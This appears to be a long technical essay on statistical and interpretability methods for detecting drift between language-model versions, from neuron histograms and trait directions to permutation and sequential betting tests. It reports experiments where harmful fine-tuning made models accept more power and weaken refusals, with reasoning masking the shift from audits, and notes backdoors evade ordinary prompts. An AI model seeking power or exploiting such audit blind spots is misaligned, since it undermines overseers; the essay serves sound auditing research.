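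Engineers faced a similar problem when they began running networks at low precision. An 8-bit format typically has 127 levels above zero. If these levels were spread evenly up to 2,622, they would be about 21 apart, and all but about 100 of the 40,000 activations would round to zero. *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference* (2020) describes the standard remedy of clipping the largest values so that the levels can be closer together.

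A program can choose the clipping point by comparing histograms. It records the original activations, tries many clipping points, and keeps the one that gives the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and rounded values. *Benchmarking the Reliability of Post-training Quantization* (2023) used 2,048 bins for this. *Hardware-Aware Neural Network Compilation with Learned Optimization* (2025) used the same number and tried 100 clipping points. As in recognising objects by colour, this only requires ranking the options, not setting a threshold for how large a divergence counts as drift.

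### Changes in how neurons vary together

Because LLaMA2-7B has massive activations in only two channels, a separate histogram for each channel limits the problem they cause to those two. Software testers already treated neurons individually in 2018, when Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues published *DeepGauge* to assess how thoroughly a set of test inputs exercised a network. They divided each neuron's range on the training data into k equal sections and measured coverage, the share of sections that at least one test input reached.

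Coverage depends heavily on k. For a small network that reads handwritten digits, 10,000 test images covered 70.4% of the sections with k = 1,000 and 39.7% with k = 10,000. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because 10,000 values drawn uniformly at random would reach about 63% of 10,000 sections.

Coverage also ignores how many inputs land in each section, an objection raised in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021). A histogram records these counts, but separate histograms for each neuron don't show which neurons are high on the same prompts. Suppose two neurons are each high on half of the prompts, the same half in the old version and opposite halves in the new one. Neither histogram changes, but a later neuron that responds only when both are high goes from responding to half of the prompts to none.

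The 2021 paper proposed measuring covariance, which shows whether two neurons tend to rise together. If low is 0 and high is 1, the covariance in this example goes from 0.25 to −0.25. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticised the coverage measure based on covariance because adding tests can lower it and because it depends on the order of the tests. These faults matter less when an analyst is comparing the covariances of two versions on the same prompts rather than measuring coverage.

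The number of pairs is a bigger obstacle. A layer with 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs, far too many to estimate well from 200 prompts. Covariance also misses patterns among three or more neurons. If a third neuron is high exactly when only one of two independent neurons is high, every pair still has a covariance of zero.

New internal values are not a reliable sign of trouble either. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coverage measures, including neuron sections and covariance, on language models. Altered inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than altered inputs that caused none. The measures mostly responded to the inputs being new. A drift test varies the model rather than the inputs, but the analyst faces the same difficulty in telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

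### Neurons that no longer correspond

Comparing neuron 5 in the old version with neuron 5 in the new one assumes that both do the same job, but nothing in the network guarantees this. If someone swaps two neurons in the middle of a network along with all their connections, the model gives the same answers as before, but the histograms at both positions may change completely.

Separately trained models need not perform the same function in the same place. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five models trained from different random starting points, looking for matching neurons at any position. Across 100 million tokens, only 1 to 5% of neurons had a counterpart that consistently responded to the same inputs.

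When a new version continues the old one's training, its neurons keep their roles at first, but those roles can shift gradually. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed a code model through two trillion tokens of training. For each of 169 elements of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly. Two measurements of the same checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) agreed on 84% of these neurons, which provides a null test for comparing checkpoints.

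For the 16 elements where Wilam could measure it, the model's prediction error stopped improving within the first 4% of training. The sets of neurons kept changing for all 169 elements, and by the end of training only 14% of the neurons from the 4% mark were still in their sets. Removing the earlier set at the end of training did not do clearly more damage than removing random neurons, so other neurons had taken over its function.

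*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that the small minority of neurons with counterparts in other models were highly stable during training, especially in later layers. Few silent updates are likely to involve anything near two trillion tokens. Wilam also found that the neurons changed more slowly in a final phase with smaller training steps, although the training data changed at the same time. Comparing histograms neuron by neuron is therefore more defensible after light retraining than after long retraining, and it makes little sense for two models trained separately.

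### Projecting activations on a trait direction

An analyst can combine the activations of thousands of neurons into a single number that relates to a trait, rather than examining each neuron separately. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to do this for traits such as flattery. A program generates prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite, then subtracts the average activations for the second set from those for the first. The result is a direction, a list with one weight per neuron. Adding the flattery direction to a model's activations made it flatter users, which suggests that the direction influences the trait rather than just correlating with it. Anthropic has also mapped an "Assistant Axis", a direction associated with helpful, professional characters.

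Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five instructions in favour and five against, and combined each with 30 questions. This gives 150 sets of activations on each side. With h⁺ and h⁻ for the two averages, the direction is

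d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖,

where the bars mean length, so d has length 1. They then ran the model on 115 neutral prompts. If h is the average of those activations, the reading for the trait is

h · d,

which multiplies each neuron's average activation by its weight in d and adds up the results. Drift is the new reading minus the old one, with d fixed from the old version.

Projecting activations onto a direction can reveal a small shift spread over many neurons. Suppose 4,096 neurons have independent, normally distributed values with equal variance, and each neuron's mean moves by 0.05 standard deviations between versions. The total variation distance for each neuron is only about 0.02. If the direction's weights are equal in size and each neuron's shift has the same sign as its weight, the projection moves by 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2 standard deviations, and its total variation distance is about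 0.89.

The reading needs no bins, but opposite changes on different prompts can cancel out in the average. A histogram of the 115 separate projections could show those changes. Neither the average nor the histogram would detect a change that does not alter any of the seven projections.

Nghiem and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow topic, such as harmful medical advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They classed a checkpoint as dangerous if another AI model rated more than 6% of its scored answers as misaligned. A program fitted to earlier training runs predicted this rate from the seven readings. In 36 new runs on four models, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones.

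The choice of directions affected how many dangerous checkpoints the method missed. Seven random directions missed 44%, and seven based on style, such as humour and formality, missed 37%. The method also rarely gave advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the answers crossed the limit in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four.

The program also worked unevenly on other models and kinds of training. It initially missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and still missed 16% after the researchers refitted it to that model. Long retraining may require new directions, since *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that such directions keep changing throughout a model's first training phase, though mostly near the beginning.

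### Kaplan's test with known doses

Nghiem and colleagues checked internal readings against answers, but the answers may not show what a model has learned. Kaplan investigated this by producing drift in known amounts. He further trained two open models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share with subtly harmful answers, which he called the dose, from 0 to 100%. The reference was the version trained only on correct answers, so any difference came from the harmful content, not the extra training.

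One model, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason in writing before it answers, and this reasoning can be switched off. The other, Llama 3.1 8B, has no reasoning phase. The main test, which was unrelated to medicine, measured whether the model would accept more resources, access or influence than its task required. Kaplan wrote 30 questions for this test and used six paraphrases of each. Another AI model labelled each reply, and only a clear refusal of the extra power counted as aligned.

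Every version answered every question twice, which gave a measure of the noise. Across 40 pairs of samples, the two aligned rates typically differed by about 3 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two pairs, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models' randomness. Labelling accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would improve the test more than using a better labeller.

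Kaplan then calculated the minimum detectable drift as 2.8 standard errors. A result has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, and if the true drift is 0.84 standard errors larger than that, the result will be significant 80% of the time. The minimum detectable drift was 3.2 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, at a 75% dose. It was 6.5 to 8 points in comparisons with reasoning off and 8 to 11 for Llama, because the answers in those comparisons varied more. Halving any of these numbers would require four times as many questions.

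The table shows how far the aligned rate moved from the reference, in percentage points, and how far Qwen's internal power-seeking reading moved, as a share of its shift at the full dose:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
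| Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Qwen's power-seeking reading | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

At a 75% dose, Qwen's answers with reasoning on moved by 1.2 points, well within the noise. With reasoning off, answers from the same weights moved by 30 points, and the power-seeking reading had already shifted by 71% of its full amount. On medical questions it had not seen in training, the 75% version gave harmful advice 2% of the time with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

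The result with reasoning on is good evidence that any change in those answers was small. Kaplan put the bound at about 3 points for the first 75% version and 4 for a second one trained from a different random start. Differences between servers could add as many as 3 more points, which would still leave the total far below 30.

### How reasoning kept the shift out of the answers

In a separate experiment at the 75% dose, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the drift from 21 points to 5, although Kaplan usually had to cut the model off before it had finished reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots reduced the drift from 23 points to 15, but the evidence for this is weaker.

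Misaligned reasoning came before an aligned answer in only 6 of 349 replies from the 75% version, so the model did not appear to be planning something harmful and then giving an acceptable answer. Kaplan suggests that the harmful examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers when it does not reason first. Reasoning may also give the model's original safety training more influence. Training on examples that include reasoning would test the first explanation, but Kaplan has not done this.

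An auditor who tests only the default setting could therefore approve a model that behaves quite differently when a customer turns reasoning off to save money. Testing with reasoning off revealed much of what the activations did, so an auditor can discover this without them. But Kaplan used two small models and produced the drift on purpose, so nobody yet knows whether reasoning has as strong an effect in larger models or after a provider's ordinary updates.

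### Pooled scores and finer scales

Kaplan also nearly missed the drift because a preliminary run pooled seven kinds of behaviour, tested with 47 questions, into one score. Even at the 100% dose, with reasoning on, that score fell by only 2.6 points (95% confidence interval for the change, −8.2 to +2.4). But the aligned rate had fallen by about 18 points for self-interest and about 16 for accepting oversight, although the second result was borderline.

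Pooling scores, like merging bins, hides large changes in a few categories. If two of seven equally weighted scores fall by 18 and 16 points and the rest don't change, the average falls by about 5. The confidence interval implies a minimum detectable drift of about 7.6 points, so the pooled test would probably have missed that fall. But the largest of seven changes may be large by chance, so Kaplan retested the two behaviours that had moved, using newly written questions. The fall in self-interest shrank from 18 to 12 points but remained significant.

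Kaplan also tried finer bins. A second AI model rated the stored replies from 1, clearly misaligned, to 7, clearly aligned, in place of the yes-or-no labels. The results for self-interest were:

| Version compared with the reference | Aligned label, percentage points | Average rating, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on, 75% dose | −1.2 | −0.02 |
| Qwen, reasoning on, 100% dose | −12.1 | −0.60 |
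| Qwen, reasoning off, 75% dose | −30.4 | −1.74 |
| Qwen, reasoning off, 100% dose | −42.9 | −2.28 |
| Llama, 75% dose | −18.6 | −1.28 |

The finer scale did not show the shift either, just as the labels had not. With reasoning on, 97% of the reference version's replies scored 7, so the other six bins together held only 3%, or about five replies in 180. The scale could have shown replies falling from 7 to 6, but hardly any did, and it could not show a reply becoming slightly worse while still scoring 7.

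The ratings, which have more bins than the labels, showed a small shift in Llama after training on correct advice that the labels did not show. But the ratings did not show a change in Qwen with reasoning on, whose refusals of harmful requests fell from 79% in the reference version to 62% at the full dose. Kaplan recommends questions on which the model starts away from both ends of the scale. Its answers can then move in either direction, however many bins there are.

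### Why internal change is not proof of harm

The power-seeking reading followed the dose closely, but it also shifted after harmless training. About two-thirds of the total shift in Qwen's reading came from training on correct medical advice, and the rest came from adding harmful content. The correct advice did not make the model accept more power, so an analyst who compared only the original and final models could have mistaken most of the shift for an increase in power-seeking.

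The random start of training also affects the readings. Two models trained on the same fully harmful data differed by 16% of the full power-seeking shift, so the 20% reading at a dose of 25% is weak evidence alone. Choosing different test prompts changed the readings by only 1 to 3%, so error bars calculated from the prompts alone will be far too narrow.

Nghiem and colleagues found similar limits in a matched experiment that trained each model on either dangerous or sensible answers to the same questions about extreme sports. For the Llama and Qwen models, the sensible answers produced 72% and 65% as much internal movement as the dangerous ones. Yet after sensible training, at most 0.46% of any model's answers were misaligned, compared with 7 to 26% after dangerous training. Using the pattern across all seven traits, the program still separated the two groups well, missing 6.2% of dangerous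 checkpoints and wrongly flagging 0.9% of safe ones. A combination of readings can therefore be informative even when the size of the movement is a poor guide.

With reasoning off, training on correct advice lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests by 31 percentage points in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, so they need repeating, but they fit earlier findings that ordinary further training can weaken refusals. The internal shift may therefore have reflected a real safety problem, though a different one from its label.

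To separate harmful change from ordinary change, an analyst needs a second model given the same amount of training on harmless data. A provider can make one before releasing an update, but an outside auditor usually can't, because the auditor has neither the old weights nor the training data. The auditor has to rely on the model's answers, but can collect them with reasoning both on and off where the provider offers the choice.

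## Fixing the bins in advance and testing several grids together

An outside auditor often has only a model's answers, but can still decide when to choose the bins. A test at the 5% level has a 5% false-positive rate only if the auditor chose the grid without seeing which responses came from which version. If the auditor instead runs ten independent tests at this level on an unchanged model and reports drift when any of them is significant, the probability of a false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

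A sample that looks unusual on one grid tends to look unusual on others, so tests on ten grids of the same responses are not independent. Their combined false-alarm rate is below the 40% expected from ten independent tests, but still above 5%. For two grids, with 2 and 4 equally likely bins, the rate is about 8.1% in large samples, compared with 9.75% for two independent tests. Adding grids of 10 and 50 bins raises it further, to at most 18.5%, the rate for four independent tests.

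The same problem can arise when the analyst calculates only one p-value. In the milder version of the four-quarter example, with 300 responses per version, joining the two outer quarters and the two inner quarters gave p = 0.014. There are seven ways to join four quarters into two groups, and this grouping gives the largest chi-square. If the analyst chose it after looking at the histograms, the fair comparison is with the largest of the seven chi-squares that an unchanged model would produce. That largest chi-square equals or exceeds the observed one about 7% of the time, so the corrected p-value is about 0.07.

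### A procedure for one comparison

The analyst should choose the measurement and the grid before collecting the new version's responses. An earlier batch from the old version can show where the common values lie and which rare outcomes need their own bins. If no such batch exists, the analyst can pool the responses of both versions and choose the grid with the version labels hidden. *MMD-Fuse* (Biggs et al., 2023) applies the same principle to similarity scores. Choosing the score from the data keeps the test well calibrated if shuffling the labels would not change the choice.

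Setting the boundaries at percentiles of the old sample and then testing that same sample breaks this rule. A shuffle changes which responses count as old, so the analyst would have to recalculate the boundaries after every shuffle. It is simpler to set the boundaries from a separate batch.

If another AI model scores the responses, that model has to stay fixed too. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) replaced one Gemini model with another as the judge of the same chatbot responses. The average score rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on four of five criteria, on a scale from 0 to 1. Li's remedy is to keep up to 200 human-rated responses and have the judge rescore them at regular intervals. These responses and ratings never change, so any lasting shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings comes from the judge.

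Next, the analyst runs the whole planned test on two batches from the old version, collected some days apart. A permutation test doesn't account for differences between days, such as different hardware. If these null tests are significant much more often than one time in 20, the batches differ by more than random sampling, and a significant result for the new version would be hard to interpret. Kaplan's null comparisons passed this check.

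For the real comparison, the shuffling must match how the analyst collected the data. *Minimax optimality of permutation tests* states that the labels must be exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning that rearranging them leaves the probabilities of the data the same. Responses to the same prompt often resemble one another, which can violate this condition.

Suppose each version answers 20 prompts ten times each, and the two versions get different prompts. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt is 0.5, each version's 200 responses carry about as much information as 36 independent ones. Shuffling individual responses treats all 200 as independent, so with two bins, an unchanged model would fail a 5% test about 40% of the time. The analyst should instead shuffle whole prompts, keeping the ten responses to each prompt together.

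The comparison is better when both versions get the same prompts. For each prompt, the analyst randomly decides whether to swap the two versions' whole sets of responses. Shuffling single responses across prompts would mix the differences between prompts into the baseline and could hide a real change. But swapping whole sets requires enough prompts. Five prompts allow only 32 arrangements, and swapping all five gives the same distance as swapping none, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 0.0625.

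The analyst should report the smallest change that the test would probably have found. For the share of responses in one bin, this is about 2.8 standard errors. If an old version refuses 10% of requests and each sample contains 200 independent responses, the smallest detectable change is 8.4 percentage points. For a whole grid, the analyst can replace a growing share of old responses with altered ones and record the share at which the test detects the change 80% of the time.

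### The smallest p-value from several grids

An analyst who doesn't know what kind of change to expect can use several grids without inflating the false-alarm rate. The analyst calculates a p-value for each grid and uses the smallest as the test statistic. The smallest of several p-values tends to be low even by chance, so the analyst compares it with the smallest p-values from shuffled data.

*Consistent distribution-free K-sample and independence tests for univariate random variables* (Heller et al., 2014) gives the steps. The program shuffles the labels many times and calculates the statistic for every grid after each shuffle. It converts each statistic into a p-value by ranking it among the values for the same grid, then keeps the smallest p-value from each shuffle. The final p-value is the share of all data sets, shuffled and real, whose smallest p-value is no higher than that of the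 real data. Using the same shuffles for every grid accounts for the correlation between grids.

In the original four-quarter example, there were 200 responses per version, and the new version's shares were 40, 10, 10 and 40%. If the scores are spread evenly within each quarter, typical results are:

| Bins | Chi-square | p-value for this grid alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 39.6 | 0.00000001 |
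| 10 | about 38 | 0.00002 |
| 50 | about 79 | 0.004 |

With 9,999 shuffles, no p-value can be below 1 in 10,000. The real data would normally reach this minimum with 4 and with 10 bins. The shuffle that is most extreme with 2 bins also reaches it, as does the one that is most extreme with 50. The combined p-value is therefore about 3 in 10,000, which is still very strong evidence of change even though the test included the useless two-bin grid.

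When the evidence is weaker, testing extra grids noticeably reduces the chance of detecting drift. A simple alternative to shuffling is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally, so that each of the four grids is tested at p = 0.0125. For the milder change with 300 responses per version, this lowers the power of the four-bin grid from about 50% to 30%, although the other grids may make up some of the loss. An analyst who had chosen the two halves in advance would have had only 5% power. In the refusal example, the same correction raises the minimum detectable drift from 8.4 to 10 percentage points.

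Heller and colleagues measured this cost in simulations. For each number of bins, their program tried every possible set of boundaries and kept the highest score. They then compared the smallest-p-value method with the best number of bins, which an analyst would not know in practice:

| Difference between the two distributions | Best number of bins | Power with that number | Power of the smallest-p-value method |
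|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow spike | 3 | 89% | 83% |
| Three overlapping groups against four | 10 | 86% | 80% |
| Many narrow spikes | 34 | 88% | 79% |

The method lost 6 to 10 percentage points. Always using three bins would have been best for the single spike, but according to Heller and colleagues it would have reduced power by 20% in the second case and 58% in the third.

*Simulation Studies For Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Methods For Univariate Data* (2024) describes a version that tries 2 to 10 bins. When values repeat, this version places boundaries only between distinct values, which suits measurements such as Facchini's investment amounts.

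### What the theory says about the cost

Testing several grids also helps an analyst who doesn't know how smooth the densities are. Ingster (2000), in *Adaptive chi-square tests*, studied the comparison of one sample with a known distribution and showed that a collection of chi-square tests with increasing numbers of bins achieves the optimal rate across a range of smoothness. Some loss from not knowing the smoothness is unavoidable, but it grows extremely slowly with the sample size.

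*Minimax optimality of permutation tests* extends the idea to two samples. It uses grids of 2, 4, 8 and so on bins along each axis, and applies the Bonferroni correction. Ignoring constants, this reduces the effective number of responses from n to n / log log n, where log is the natural logarithm. At n = 200, this is like losing 80 responses. According to the paper, the loss is probably larger than necessary, because Ingster's results suggest dividing by √(log log n) instead, which would be like losing about 45.

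These formulas describe how the penalty grows, not which grids an analyst should use. For a single measurement and 200 responses per version, the paper's rule calls for 14 grids, the finest with 16,384 bins. Grids with far more bins than responses would add almost nothing but would still use up part of the 5%. Four or five grids make more sense for such a small sample.

### Shifted grids and overlapping bins

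The smallest-p-value method can combine grids with different starting points as well as different widths. Another option is to average a distance over many starting points. In an earlier example, 60 of 200 scores moved from 0.49 to 0.51. With bins 0.10 wide, the total variation distance is 0.30 if a boundary falls between the two values and 0 otherwise. A randomly placed boundary separates them 20% of the time, so the average distance is 0.06.

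Overlapping bins achieve something similar with a single grid. Suppose the bins have centres 0.10 apart, and each score's weight is split between the two nearest centres, with more going to the closer one. If the centres are at 0.45 and 0.55, a score of 0.49 gives 60% of its weight to the first and 40% to the second. A score of 0.51 reverses those shares, so only a fifth of each score's weight moves and the distance is again 0.06. Other positions of the centres give distances between 0.03 and 0.06.

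Averaging scores across grids makes a test less sensitive to narrow changes. Heller and colleagues point out that when the only difference is one narrow spike, very few sets of three bins isolate it, so most of the grids in the average miss it. Taking the highest score over all grids works better in that case. The maximum therefore suits an auditor looking for a new stock refusal of exactly 23 words, while the average suits one who wants to ignore tiny shifts across a bin boundary.

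The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no bins, but it can still flag tiny shifts. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is the same as trying every split into two bins and keeping the largest difference. For the 60 scores that moved from 0.49 to 0.51, the gap is 0.30, more than twice the 5% limit of about 0.14 for two samples of 200.

The test is also weak when opposite changes partly cancel in the cumulative shares. In the original four-quarter example, the gap is about 0.15 and p is about 0.02, which is far weaker evidence than the chi-square test with four bins gives.

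### A kernel's bandwidth acts like a bin width

Kernel tests, such as the one Gao and colleagues used to compare texts, also avoid bins. But if the kernel equals 1 for two responses in the same bin and 0 for any other pair, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is again Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)², which compares two histograms.

Averaging this sum over all starting points produces a kernel without boundaries. If two values are a distance d apart and the bins have width w, they share a bin with probability

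k = 1 − d/w,

or 0 if d is greater than w. The averaged binned test is therefore exactly a kernel test with this k as its kernel. The bin width has not disappeared. It now determines how far apart two responses can be and still count as similar, a distance called the kernel's bandwidth.

The more common Gaussian kernel, e^(−d²/2h²), has a bandwidth h with the same role. If h is very small, every response resembles only itself, as in a grid so fine that no two responses share a bin. If h is much larger than the range of the data, the MMD is approximately

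(difference between the two means)² / h².

In the four-quarter example, both means are 0.50, so this approximation is 0. A very wide kernel is only slightly better at detecting the change than the grid with two halves.

*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) tested how bandwidth affects power by comparing five fixed bandwidths from 0.1 to 10 with the median heuristic, which sets the bandwidth from the typical distance between data points. The false-positive rate stayed near 5% for all six choices, but power was noticeably lower at 0.1 and 10. The median heuristic was about as good as the best fixed bandwidth, and sometimes better. It is a reasonable default, but for a bimodal measurement (one with two widely separated peaks) it can choose a bandwidth too wide to show changes within each peak.

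More data does not fully solve the problem. *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing* (2026) notes that a test with a fixed bandwidth is optimal if the size of a change is defined by the MMD, but not if it is defined by the squared difference between the densities, because the bandwidth then has to change with the sample size. Statisticians have therefore built kernel tests that combine many bandwidths and calibrate them together, as the smallest-p-value method does with grids.

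### Testing the same model every day

Repeating a valid test creates the same problem as trying several grids. An auditor who tests an unchanged model with fresh samples every day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days, and should expect about 18 false alarms over a year. The hourly monitoring by Chauvin and colleagues allowed over half a million comparisons. At the 5% level, these would produce about 27,000 false alarms if nothing changed, which helps explain why the researchers used a much stricter rule.

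Li simulated the common practice of repeating a z-test, a standard test for a difference in averages, after every new observation. Although the judge had not changed, the test raised a false alarm in 75% of 60 runs on one dataset and 67% on another.

Dividing the 5% by 365 would control the false alarms for a year of daily tests. But the auditor would need almost three times as many responses a day to keep the same sensitivity, and would have to decide in advance when to stop. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes change-point detection, which is designed to find a change quickly while limiting false alarms. Many of its classical methods require knowing the old distribution or assuming a simple shape for it. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes these requirements as impractical for the text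 that language models read and write.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a test that allows the auditor to check the result after every response and stop at any time. The auditor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on differences between the versions. For each new prompt, both versions respond, and a program scores the responses as b for the old version and b′ for the new one. The wealth is then updated as follows:

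new wealth = old wealth × (1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)).

The bet is a function φ, which must stay strictly between −½ and ½ and may depend only on earlier responses. If the versions behave identically, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average, so the wealth stays the same on average whatever the bet. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. For a 5% test, the auditor reports drift when the wealth reaches 20.

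In the three-outcome example from the start, refusals rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose φ is −0.4 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The wealth grows by 40% when only the new version refuses, falls by 40% when only the old one does, and otherwise stays the same. If the two versions refuse independently, these events have probabilities of 18% and 8%, and the wealth typically reaches 20 after about 150 prompts.

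If nothing has changed, each event has a probability of 9%. The average wealth stays at 1, but only because of rare lucky runs, and the typical wealth shrinks by about 1.6% per prompt. After 500 unchanged prompts, the typical wealth would be about 0.0004. If behaviour changed at that point, it would take about 400 more prompts to bring the wealth back to 1, so a long quiet period can delay detection. Smaller bets reduce this loss.

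Richter and colleagues train a small neural network on all earlier responses to choose φ. The network can look for the regions where the versions differ most because it bets only on responses it has not yet seen. In an ordinary test, this search would be cheating. An auditor can also use bins, with one value of φ for each. To use four grids, the auditor gives each a starting wealth of ¼ and adds up the results. If only one grid shows the change, its wealth has to grow 80-fold instead of 20-fold, which takes about 46% more prompts.

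Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models, saved ten altered versions of each, and measured how toxic the responses were. With up to 2,000 responses per run, the test detected even the versions closest to the original Llama 3 8B in almost 80% of runs. For null tests, they compared two sets of responses from the same model, generated with different random seeds. The false-positive rate stayed below 5% for all three models, though with only 24 runs each.

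The auditor can also make the test ignore small changes by choosing a tolerance ε and dividing every factor in the wealth formula by e^ε. Here the distance between versions is the largest average difference between φ(b) and φ(b′) that the network could achieve, which is always below the total variation distance of the scores. Richter and colleagues set ε to 0.0038, the estimated effect of changing Llama's sampling settings, such as temperature. At that tolerance, the test still detected all five versions they had further trained on unrelated tasks.

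The right tolerance is hard to determine because the estimated distance between some versions kept rising as the network was given more data. In two settings, the test flagged 3 of 24 runs when the estimated distance was within the tolerance. These flags could be due to chance or an error in the estimate.

The test has to end when the auditor runs out of responses from the old version, and its result depends on the choice of score and prompts. Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed to detect backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only after a particular trigger, because ordinary prompts may never contain that trigger.
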